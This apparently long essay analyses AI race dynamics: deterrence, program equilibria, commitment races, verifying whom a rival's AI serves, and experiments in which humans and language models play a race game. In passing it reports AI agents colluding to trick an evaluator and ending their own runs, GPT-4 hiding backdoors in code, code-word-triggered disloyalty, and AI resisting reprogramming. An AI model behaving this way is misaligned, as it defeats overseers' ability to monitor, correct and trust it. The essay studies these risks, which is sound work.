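Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted MAIM. They also say that in most projections, automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is complying.

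Their first reply is right about the danger but does not show that MAIM reduces it. The threat of sabotage gives a state that is holding back a reason to prove it, but it also gives a racing state a stronger reason to hide. MIRI adds that the argument about inspections is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but is supposed to obtain them by making that threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with espionage and add inspections later, which could work if the early spying were accurate enough to avoid a mistaken attack.

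MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centres, which inspectors could see more easily. But an early line is harder to enforce by threat, because crossing it leads less directly to superintelligence. If crossing it raised *p* to only 8%, the lagging state's expected loss would be 8, and it would not accept a loss of 10 to prevent that.

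In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether faster development would be safer. Kreps argues that the danger comes mainly from a long period in which states are unsure of each other's progress, so moving faster could be safer if rivals could observe it. Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous, because the balance could seem to shift within weeks and a state might strike on incomplete information. A slower race allows more false alarms but gives states more time to check them. Kreps assumes that governments can see test results and the scale of training, and Arnold's doubts are largely about whether they can.

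Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection, think inspectors could not tell civilian and military AI apart without learning too many secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military systems to carry watermarks or use separate hardware. These measures might prevent some mistaken attacks on ordinary services, but they would not reveal whether a commercial laboratory had automated its research, the step Hendrycks and Khoja most want to monitor.

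### How much would the lagging state lose?

In his contribution to the collection, Fearon questions the size of *L*. He doubts that even a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state. Thousands of steps in a disarming strike would have to succeed on the first attempt, with no realistic way to test the whole plan. The target could also add decoys, hide weapons or find other ways to deliver them. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous.

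If Fearon is right, a nuclear state has less reason to sabotage the leader. Suppose that the 30% risk consists of a 25% chance that the leader becomes dominant and a 5% chance of a disaster that harms everyone. If the lagging state would lose 20 instead of 100 from the leader's dominance, its expected loss falls from 30 to 10, which is no more than it would lose by sabotaging the leader. Fearon's argument does not apply to the loss from an AI that escapes control, so a state that feared this more than dominance might still attack.

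Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe, even if the decisive weapon they fear is impossible. He advises a leading state not to exaggerate the military power that AI will bring, but he notes that AI companies have strong incentives to exaggerate it because that attracts investment. He also thinks China might not want to attack. It could wait for American companies to make the discoveries, then copy them and try to put them to better use. If that were its plan, sabotage would destroy the research it hoped to copy.

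## Could AI systems make agreements binding?

Promises and threats between rival projects are hard to believe, because whoever makes them can later change course. A project's commitments might be easier to believe if it could fix in advance how its AI system would act and let rivals check. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong considered a simpler possibility, in which the winner of the race uses its AI to enforce safety rules on everyone else, provided the AI causes no disaster. The world would then have a chance to "go slow" on later steps.

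This would not make the first step safer, since enforcement begins only after someone has won the race. It may even make winning more attractive, because the winner would write the rules. Rivals that want an agreement before then need enforcers they both trust.

### Inspectors copied from a tested original

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) described how brain emulations could supply such enforcers. All copies of a saved emulation start with the same motives, so a government could put some copies through psychological tests and staged situations, examine their software directly, and then employ other copies. Experience might change a copy's loyalties, so the government would delete each one after a short period of work and start a fresh one.

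The scheme needs emulations that accept deletion for a shared aim. Shulman called a group of related emulations with this attitude a superorganism. He thought some people already had suitable views, because they would regard a recent copy as a continuation of their own life, or would give their life for their country. He also expected competition to favour superorganisms, because an employer that can freely copy and delete its workers can always use them at their most productive.

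Suppose two states distrust each other, and each staffs its government with copies from its own superorganism. They could form joint inspection teams with members from both. An open-source program would protect the team from tampering, and every member would see the same sensor readings. Each member could raise the alarm independently, and all messages would be public and too short to hide a code. The team would regularly return to an earlier saved state, so it could not carry the host's secrets home. These resets would ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Daley expects in an agreement on chips.

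In a January 2010 Oxford seminar titled *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the same reasoning to intelligent programs in general. AI companies now routinely start many copies of a model from one saved file, so copying and resetting no longer depend on future technology, but finding out what a model is loyal to is much harder.

Completely loyal copies are also dangerous. Shulman noted that a ruler could make a tyranny permanent by filling the army, bureaucracy and police with them, perhaps using one copy to watch each resident. Superorganisms might also be harder to deter. Ordinary people would see a first strike as a disaster if retaliation would kill 90% of their population, even if the strike destroyed the enemy. A superorganism might not, because it could replace its lost members as soon as it had new hardware.

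In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that a team or firm can maintain shared values more easily than a nation can. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and resetting them all to one original discards what they learned. He thought property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the same benefits more efficiently. These objections are stronger against a whole economy of identical minds than against an inspection team, which is small and does one job. His alternative is also weaker between two nuclear-armed states, which have no court to enforce their contracts.

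### Programs that read each other

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a legal contract as a conditional commitment, in which each party commits to honour the contract if the other does. Two computer programs could make the same kind of commitment without a court if each could read the other's code.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied a game in which each player submits a program that chooses on the player's behalf. Because programs are text, each one can read the others before it chooses. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could gain by submitting a different one.

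Tennenholtz's solution to the prisoner's dilemma is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. In an AI race, it would choose to be careful if the rival's program were identical and hasty otherwise. The table shows one project's expected payoff, using the first example with an enmity of 0.5 and a 10% risk from haste.

| This project's program | Rival is always careful | Rival is always hasty | Rival is careful only with a copy |
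|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Always hasty | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Careful only with a copy | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.75 |

If both projects submit the program that is careful only when the rival's program is an exact copy, each has an expected payoff of 0.75. If one project submits anything else, the rival's program hurries because the texts differ, and the project that switched expects at most 0.675. Unlike in the ordinary dilemma, a project cannot switch to hurrying without making its rival hurry too.

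Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to harm it. In this race, a project can always secure 0.675 by hurrying. Two programs that always hurry are therefore still in equilibrium, and so are many unequal bargains. For example, one project might always be careful while the other hurries with a probability of 20%. The careful project would then get 0.69 and the other 0.78. Both do better than if they always hurried, but each would prefer the bargain that favours it.

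### Cooperation without identical code

The copy test is fragile. If one project's programmers add a single space to their code, the programs no longer match and both hurry. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023) that AI systems with different jobs might need different code. Rival states would also be unlikely to build identical systems.

One repair replaces the copy test with a proof. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of a MIRI workshop, describes programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate too, and otherwise defect. Two such programs will cooperate with each other, although each seems to be waiting for the other, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Let *C* be the statement that both programs cooperate. Anyone who reads the programs can prove that if a proof of *C* exists,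 then *C* is true, because each program cooperates when it finds such a proof. Löb's theorem says that a formal system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. So a proof of *C* exists, and both programs will cooperate if they search for long enough to find it.

These programs can have different code, and a false promise doesn't work on either. But the result depends on whether a program needs proof to cooperate or proof to defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) pairs a program that defects unless it can prove the other will cooperate with one that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect. Neither finds a proof, so the first defects and the second cooperates. In the race, the defector's expected payoff would be 0.90 and the cooperator's 0.45. A state that presumed its rival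 was complying could lose in the same way to one that demanded proof.

Another repair, proposed in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018), is a program that usually simulates its opponent and copies what it does, but occasionally just cooperates. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If two such programs each cooperate unconditionally 1% of the time, their chain of nested simulations ends after about 100 steps on average, and both cooperate. A project that always hurried against this program would expect 0.677 instead of 0.75.

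The method is harder to use with more than two players. If three projects each simulate both of the others, every simulation starts almost two more on average, so the number of simulations can keep growing, a problem that *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) compares to a hydra. An agreement between three AI companies would need a different design.

Simulation might also support a promise to share the prize. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a game in which one player can send another $10, which triples on the way, and the recipient decides how much of the $30 to return. A selfish recipient returns nothing, so the first player sends nothing. But an AI recipient might return $15 if it suspected it was in a simulation that the first player was running to decide whether to send the money. A lagging state could test the leader's AI this way before accepting a deal. However,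 the test works only if the AI cannot tell it from reality, and the lagging state would struggle to simulate a world in which the leader had already won.

Real rivals would see only part of each other's systems. Duclaux and colleagues studied a prisoner's dilemma with eight kinds of program and varied how much each could learn about its opponent. They measured this transparency from 0, where a program learns nothing, to 1, where it knows exactly which program it faces. In one set of runs, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident of facing a program they would cooperate with. At a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection, but at 0.48 full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it.

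The exact threshold depends on the eight programs, but a real agreement with a similar threshold could collapse after a small loss of access. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency, so a very suspicious government might reject any inspection system that its rival would accept.

All these results concern short programs. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, and researchers cannot prove from them how it will behave. Reading a program also helps only if that program makes the decisions. A state could show its rival a careful AI and run a hasty one in another data centre, so both sides would still have to track each other's chips.

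### Commitment races

An AI that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that a bargainer can gain by giving up the ability to back down, because the other side must then accept the bargainer's terms or have no deal. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. But if both drivers throw away their steering wheels at the same time, they crash.

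The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that AI systems might hurry to bind themselves in this way. Suppose two systems would normally split something worth 100 equally, but each can bind itself to demand 70. If only one does so, the other's best option is to accept 30. If both do, they fight, and each ends up with 10. An AI therefore gains on average by binding itself if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to have done so. If each binds itself half the time without seeing what the other does, they fight in a quarter of cases, and each gets 40 on average, instead of the 50 from an equal split.

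Even systems that want only a fair share could end up fighting. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies, but they define a fair bargain differently. Suppose they have 100 units to divide, and one of them can use no more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their shares, which gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same proportion of the most it could use, so the system that can use only 50 gets 33 and the other gets 67. If each system has bound itself to the standard that favours it, one demands 50 and the other 67, which adds up to 117, and neither can give way.

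People rarely carry out such extreme threats. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to find it easier, because an AI might make itself implacable by changing its own code, while a person cannot become implacable just by deciding to. If a government doubted that its rivals believed its threat of sabotage, it could let such a system decide whether to carry it out, and its rivals could do the same. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on them.

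An obvious reply is that an intelligent AI would foresee the danger and think before committing. Kokotajlo answers that AI systems would all benefit if they all learned more first, but each could gain by committing earlier than the others. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a reply from 2025, argues that they would have enough time, because an AI need only decide before it reads the other side's commitments and before its own reasoning becomes too long for the other side to simulate. That may be true of two superintelligences that can examine each other at leisure, but it is less reassuring about systems that competing companies or armies rush into use, especially if their owners choose the commitments.

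Other critics recommend refusing an unfair demand just often enough that a rival gains nothing by committing itself to it. In the example with two standards of fairness, the AI that considers 50 fair could accept the demand for 67 slightly less than 75% of the time. If a fight would leave the rival with nothing, it would expect slightly less than 50 from making the demand. If the rival insisted anyway, the two would fight about a quarter of the time instead of every time. But this rule prevents a demand only if the rival knows about it before committing itself.

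Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a slower way to make commitments, which they compare to nuclear disarmament. The players take turns removing options from their own programs, and each checks the other's last step before taking its own. This avoids the danger that both bind themselves without knowing what the other has committed to. However, some games have no sequence of steps that every player would be willing to complete.

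### Checking whom an AI works for

None of these arrangements works if the AI enforcing an agreement secretly serves one side. In the second part of his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman considers how hostile governments might come to trust the same AI as an adviser in negotiations or as the enforcer of a treaty. He thinks the problem will be fairly easy to solve once the science of AI is mature, because each government can train its own adviser and compare the answers.

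Making agreements binding is harder earlier, when one side has a large lead. The lagging side cannot judge the leader's AI without help, and the leader may refuse to hand over the model because the model is its main bargaining advantage.

Even full access might not be enough, because someone could train a model to behave normally until a secret code word makes it change sides. Shulman compared this to Windows, in which Russian or Chinese experts could not hope to find every hidden weakness. Wiblin suggested that both sides could inspect the training data and repeat the training to see whether they got the same model. Shulman replied that this would help, because a longer record gives a cheat more chances to make a mistake, but that people have managed to hide flaws even in software whose code anyone can read.

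The race example shows roughly how much suspicion would rule out an agreement. A project expects a payoff of 0.675 without a deal, 0.75 with a shared AI that keeps both sides careful, and 0.45 with one that secretly lets the rival hurry. It should therefore accept the shared AI only if it thinks the chance that the AI secretly favors the rival is below 25%. With an enmity of 0.9, the limit is 12%.

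Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that an AI system is disloyal. If a test catches 80% of disloyal systems and never rejects a loyal one, a system that passes has only a 12% chance of being disloyal. If the test catches just 20%, the chance is still 35%. A model that becomes disloyal only when given a code word would probably pass most ordinary tests, so 35% may be more realistic.

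The inspectors might also work for neither side. Duclaux and colleagues warn that AI systems that know a lot about one another may collude against the people who rely on them. They cite reports that OpenAI agents worked together to trick an evaluator in the 2026 incidents involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Shulman had expected this kind of self-sacrifice from superorganisms, but these agents were not serving an aim their owner had chosen.

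An AI that guards an agreement must also resist tampering. In the interview highlights *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, Shulman says an AI that refuses illegal orders is of little use if someone can illegally reprogram it to obey. He wants several factions or countries to have a say in its motives. But an AI that resists reprogramming could also resist attempts to correct an honest mistake, so its makers would need to agree in advance on who may change it and how.

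Shulman thinks the lagging side could learn something even from an AI it does not trust, because checking an argument is often easier than finding it. The lagging side could use its own weaker models to cross-examine the leader's AI, look for inconsistencies and require it to state its predictions before an experiment. He mentions a study by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in which GPT-4 tried to hide backdoors in its solutions to programming problems. The researchers' methods for keeping the backdoors out had some success but were not perfect.

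In 2024 Shulman thought it was still very difficult to be sure whom another company's or country's AI was loyal to. He urged governments to fund research on the problem whether or not they want a treaty, because a contractor could build a code word into the AI systems that run their own armies.

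## Should a group worried about safety build AI itself?

The Singularity Institute had a stake in these questions because its staff hoped to put together a team to build a safe superintelligence. If every extra project makes a race more dangerous, a project run by people who worry about safety might too.

### The Singularity Institute's plan

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organization that evaluates charities, interviewed the institute's staff. The staff wanted to make sure someone built "friendly" AI, whose goals would be good for people, before anyone built the unfriendly kind. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year and was still working on theory, such as how a system could keep rewriting its own code without changing its overall goal. The staff thought the project itself could cost several million dollars a year once the institute had the right theory and people.

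They were wary of publishing anything that would help people build human-level AI in general, since careless projects could use it too. Karnofsky thought a team with rare insights should be able to prove it by making something useful in a harmless area, such as speech recognition or translation. He agreed that unfriendly AI threatened humanity's survival but doubted that the institute had the right team or approach. Secrecy would create the same doubt among rival projects, since they couldn't tell whether the team was careful.

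In an online discussion from the same period, Shulman said he was fairly confident that, with plenty of money, the institute could assemble a competent team of people with doctorates from the best computer science departments, or with results in mathematics contests that one person in 100,000 achieves. He was less confident that it could attract a large share of the world's talent. The Manhattan Project had 21 scientists who had won or would later win a Nobel Prize. AI was attracting far less talent than the Manhattan Project had, so a small team could matter more, but he thought the institute still had a lot of recruiting to do.

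A critic asked how talented the team would have to be before it did more good than harm, since it might build an unfriendly AI by mistake, leak its discoveries or start an arms race. Shulman replied that talent makes both good and bad outcomes more likely. He cared more about the members' judgment and motives, the team's culture, and whether it worked out a theory of safety before writing any code. He wanted people who would abandon any design they could not show was safe, and such a team, if it failed, would probably build nothing.

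The critic's deeper worry was that the team would prove a design safe and the proof would be wrong. Security proofs in cryptography often turn out to be wrong, even though researchers have had decades to practise. Some contain mistakes, and others use a definition of security that leaves out the attack that later succeeds. Another participant pointed out that proofs about ordinary algorithms seem to fail less often. The critic answered that people can test an ordinary algorithm and easily define what it should do, and that neither is true of a friendly superintelligence.

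Shulman's plan also depends on the team being free to stop. That was plausible for a charity with a few million dollars. A group that wants to build frontier AI today needs very large data centres, and the investors who pay for them would lose money if the group stopped.

### One more source of danger

Another commenter objected that if *N* projects could each come close enough to success to cause a catastrophe, a safety group that starts its own project makes the number *N* + 1, and its good intentions might not make up for the added danger. The reply was that as *N* grows, one project adds less to the danger but just as much, or even more, to the chance of a safe outcome, because its work might help whichever project wins.

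An example with invented numbers shows when this reply works. Suppose that each existing project has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, and so does the newcomer. If the newcomer causes no disaster itself, it has a probability *b* of preventing all the others from causing one, perhaps by finishing first. Let *S* be the chance that none of the existing projects would cause a disaster. Entering reduces the overall risk if

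0.9 × [*b* + (1 − *b*)*S*] > *S*, or equivalently *b* > *S*/[9(1 − *S*)].

| Existing projects | Risk if the newcomer stays out | Risk it adds if it prevents nothing | Value of *b* that justifies entry | Its chance of finishing first if all are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 8.1 points | 47% | 33% |
| 5 | 41% | 5.9 points | 16% | 17% |
| 10 | 65% | 3.5 points | 5.9% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 88% | 1.2 points | 1.5% | 4.8% |

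If *b* is just the chance of finishing first, an average newcomer should stay out of a race between two projects but enter a race among ten. A newcomer adds less risk to the larger race because a disaster is already likely there without it.

The calculation also assumes that the other projects carry on as before. If a newcomer makes each of ten rivals hurry a little, raising each one's risk from 10% to 11%, the value of *b* that justifies entry rises from 5.9% to 11%, and an average newcomer would do better to stay out.

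Only projects that could plausibly finish matter to a group deciding whether to build AI itself. A 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of the 72 could afford to compete at the frontier.

If only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, as in the 2013 model, the effect of a new project on overall risk depends on how much safer it is than its rivals. Suppose that four projects are equally likely to win, and each would build an AI with a 20% risk of disaster. Adding a fifth equally likely winner with a 10% risk lowers the overall risk to 18%, but adding one with a 19% risk lowers it only to 19.8%. If the newcomer also pushes the other four to 21%, the overall risk becomes 18.8% with the 10% newcomer and 20.6% with the 19% newcomer,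 which is above the original 20%. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly concludes that subsidizing safety-conscious developers does not reliably make a race safer unless they are much more safety-conscious than their competitors.

A group that believes it is much safer than its rivals may be wrong, and several groups can believe this at once. If each starts building AI to beat rivals it considers careless, they create the crowded race they all feared.

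The commenter who made the objection preferred that a group build limited tools to make other people's projects less likely to go wrong. Someone who favored entering the race replied that this was a separate decision, because a group could build such tools whether or not it built superintelligence. That is true in principle, but both plans would need the same scarce researchers. A group could also gain by staying out. In the bargain that Stafford and Trager describe, the leader shares discoveries with a laggard that leaves the race.

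### Crowded races

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays the AI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

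They also find that above a critical number of firms, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms keep racing. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This is the reasoning behind Tan's cancellation effect. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms might sincerely support regulation for selfish reasons, because a common rule would reduce the pressure on all of them.

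Whether a safety group should give or receive money also depends on the critical number. Extra resources for every firm always bring AGI sooner. They make it more dangerous in a crowded market, but can make it safer in a market with few firms, because a firm that expects to benefit from AGI has a reason to spend some of the money protecting that benefit. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. If the market already had few firms, a tax on computing power could make AGI less safe.

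Gan also finds that crowding makes each company less willing to wait. He notes, however, that under some assumptions each company does less research as the field grows, and the total danger can still rise because there are more companies.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a new public project can make the race safer in some circumstances if it puts safety before speed, because it offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful. A private firm could have a similar effect if it convincingly committed to going slowly. The Singularity Institute's secret project would have had trouble doing this, because its rivals would not have known it was being cautious.

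### Joining forces

A group could also try to reduce the number of projects. Armstrong and colleagues favoured mergers in most of the races they modelled, and Bostrom made a broader case for collaboration in chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that collaborating projects have less reason to hurry and can spend more on safety. He also argued that they are less likely to fight over the result and more likely to share its benefits widely.

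Bostrom also argued that collaborators can share ideas about how to control AI, while competing teams keep them to themselves. Tomasik replied in *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* that competing teams also hide their ideas about how to make AI more capable. Secrecy therefore slows both kinds of work, and he was unsure which effect was larger. The answer may depend on what the collaborators share. A joint safety laboratory could publish its methods for controlling AI while each member kept its most capable designs private, although researchers often cannot separate the two cleanly.

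In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

The 2013 model shows how such a promise could help before anyone has to keep it. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability over the runner-up divided by the runner-up's enmity. Suppose three projects have capabilities of 1, 0.95 and 0.6, and enmity is 1. The leader's safety level is then only 0.05. If the leader trusts the runner-up to step aside, it has to stay ahead of only the third project and can raise its safety level to 0.4. But if the third project has a capability of 0.93, the leader can raise its safety level only to 0.07. When several projects are close, one company's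 promise makes little difference unless the others make it too.

The wording also lets OpenAI judge for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious enough and how close it is to success, and leaves the details to be settled case by case. Two companies could both adopt the clause and keep racing because each thought the other didn't meet its conditions. The promise would also take effect when a rival was close to success, which is when OpenAI would have the most to gain by breaking it.

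### Safety methods for every project

Instead of building AI, a group could develop better safety methods and give them to everyone. Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe examine the effect of safer technology in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, two states compete to gain a decisive advantage from a new technology, and both learn more about it over time. In each round, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. A state that waits long enough may master the technology and use it without risk.

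Making the most powerful version safer lowers the chance that each use causes a disaster, but states that would have held back may now decide to use it, an effect called risk compensation. The table uses the settings from the paper's example for a race in which one state starts ahead. For a state at the second of three levels of knowledge, each use of the weaker version carries a 5% risk.

| Enmity | Risk each time a state uses the most powerful version | What the states do | Overall risk of disaster |
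|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% | Wait, but use the weaker version if the laggard catches up | 4% |
| 0.3 | 16% | Use the most powerful version at once | 17% |
| 0.6 | 22% | Use the most powerful version at once | 24% |
| 0.6 | 16% | Use the most powerful version at once | 17% |

When enmity is 0.3, a modest safety improvement makes a disaster about four times as likely. Even if researchers cut the risk of the most powerful version to 5%, the overall risk would be about 5%, slightly higher than before their work. When enmity is 0.6, the same improvement makes the race safer because the states would have used the most powerful version anyway. Safety methods are therefore most reliably useful to bitter rivals, though these rivals may be the least willing to accept them from each other.

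Stafford, Trager and Dafoe do not conclude that researchers should stop sharing safety work, but they suggest that researchers sometimes do better to wait to share a method until it reduces the danger substantially, or to make a less powerful version of the technology safer so that states choose it instead. They give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have avoided using partly because they fear terrible mistakes. A partial safety improvement might persuade them to go ahead while large risks remained.

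Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, may be an example of risk compensation in AI. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that by making models more reliable, it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable and perhaps more dangerous ones. This is plausible, but nobody can observe what those companies would have released without it. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces a related model, notes that risk compensation can occur without competition, though competition often makes it worse.

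In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, faster safety research helps the two firms hold back. But if the hazard is low enough, both firms still race even when safety research advances almost as fast as they can.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can advance without danger if they go no faster than safety research allows, while Stafford, Trager and Dafoe consider improvements that make a dangerous choice somewhat less dangerous. A group that shares safety methods should therefore care whether they let projects proceed safely or only make a dangerous choice less frightening.

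### Can talking about a race start one?

Researchers who studied AI races also had to decide how openly to discuss them. In 2013, a friend warned Tomasik that if the idea of AI races became widely known, governments might take it seriously and start racing earlier, leaving less time for safety research. Tomasik added that government interest could make private developers hurry too. He thought that if publicity proved a serious danger, people could promote international cooperation for other reasons, without mentioning AI races.

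He also mentioned the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one member of a group can act for all of them. Suppose that publishing an idea would do harm, and that each of 20 people who know it has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmless. The chance that at least one publishes it is 64%. So someone inclined to publish should take seriously that others have decided not to.

Tomasik nevertheless leaned towards open discussion. He argued that silence would do little to stop the basic idea spreading, since it was already in popular films. Governments could not design inspections for a technology they did not understand. Thinking about the problem decades ahead would give them time to negotiate and less reason to panic, and a specific account of an arms race would persuade them better than a general appeal for world peace. He also noticed that people who studied other arms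 races rarely worried about discussing them in public, though he acknowledged that those who did worry might be keeping quiet.

He was also not sure that a race between governments would be the worst outcome. A dozen private developers might be unable to coordinate, but governments that recognized the danger might be able to impose a moratorium on them.

Some of these arguments are out of date. Tomasik thought a country would lose little by delaying because most AI research was public and powerful AI seemed decades away. The leading companies now keep most of their research private and expect powerful AI sooner. Keeping quiet about the race is no longer possible either, because company heads and governments discuss it openly.

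A group worried about safety can still choose how to describe the race. Warning about the dangers of AI can make both sides more careful. But if the race is a stag hunt, a government that hears only that its rival will never slow down has a reason to hurry, so making that claim can help start a race even if the claim is false.

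## Do people and AI companies behave as the models predict?

In the models, each project works out its best response to the others and acts on it. People may instead copy a rival out of habit, take risks because they are losing, or misjudge the odds. Researchers have looked for such behaviour in small experiments and role-play exercises. There is also real-world evidence from several public decisions that AI companies and governments made about speed and safety in 2026.

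### A race between two people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and matched them in pairs to play companies in a technology race. In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earns more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chooses Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chooses Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which round will be the last.

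The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and players who tie get 50 each. But a winner, unlike a loser, can suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

These rules create different games at different levels of risk. The table gives a player's average payoff in a nine-round race if both players follow fixed plans.

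| This player | Rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

If players could only be always safe or always unsafe, a maximum risk of 60% or 90% would make the race a stag hunt. At 10%, Unsafe would be the better plan whatever the rival did, and two unsafe players would do slightly better than two safe ones. But players can also mix safe and unsafe rounds. One unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who always chooses Safe, and it carries a setback risk of at most 10%. So players are strongly tempted to get slightly ahead at every level of risk, at least until the rival responds.

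Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before the experiment. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people who liked gambling to choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. Players often chose Unsafe even at 90%. One possible reason is that the penalty for a single unsafe round is nearly the same at both levels (last row of the table).

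They then searched for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The rival's last move was the most reliable predictor of a player's next choice. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and not significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and their rival had chosen Safe, the estimates instead link a larger lead to slightly more unsafe play.

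In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can hold back only if each responds to what the other does. Many people do copy a rival in this way without being told to. But copying can make rivals hasty as easily as careful, because one unsafe move may lead to a series of others.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which people imitate strategies that earn more. When earnings strongly affect imitation, the model predicts unsafe choices about 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. Real players showed no such drop between 60% and 90%. The model fits their choices best when earnings hardly affect imitation and people often change strategy at random. The experiment therefore gives more support to the general idea that rivals react to each other than to exact equilibrium predictions.

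The experiment also leaves out the danger that makes an AI race unusual, which is that one competitor's haste could harm everyone. A setback in the experiment hurts only the winner, so the results cannot show whether people hold back when they fear a shared disaster. This is the main point on which the models of restraint disagree. The players were also individuals playing for small sums, and they could not negotiate or inspect each other's work.

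### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game, in which Unsafe gave 1.5 steps and Safe gave one. They compared 420 records of play from seven models with 340 from the human experiment. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

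GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average but behaved differently from people. Its rival's last move accounted for 7% of what a statistical model used to predict its choices, compared with 48% for people. Claude Opus 5 responded to the stated risk much more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

Instructions had an even larger effect. Pham and colleagues told some models that the executive they represented was cautious or liked risk. The most daring description raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points compared with the most cautious one. Among people, measured taste for gambling had almost no relation to how unsafely they played. If companies or states let AI systems make decisions in a race, the systems' caution may depend mainly on what their owners tell them.

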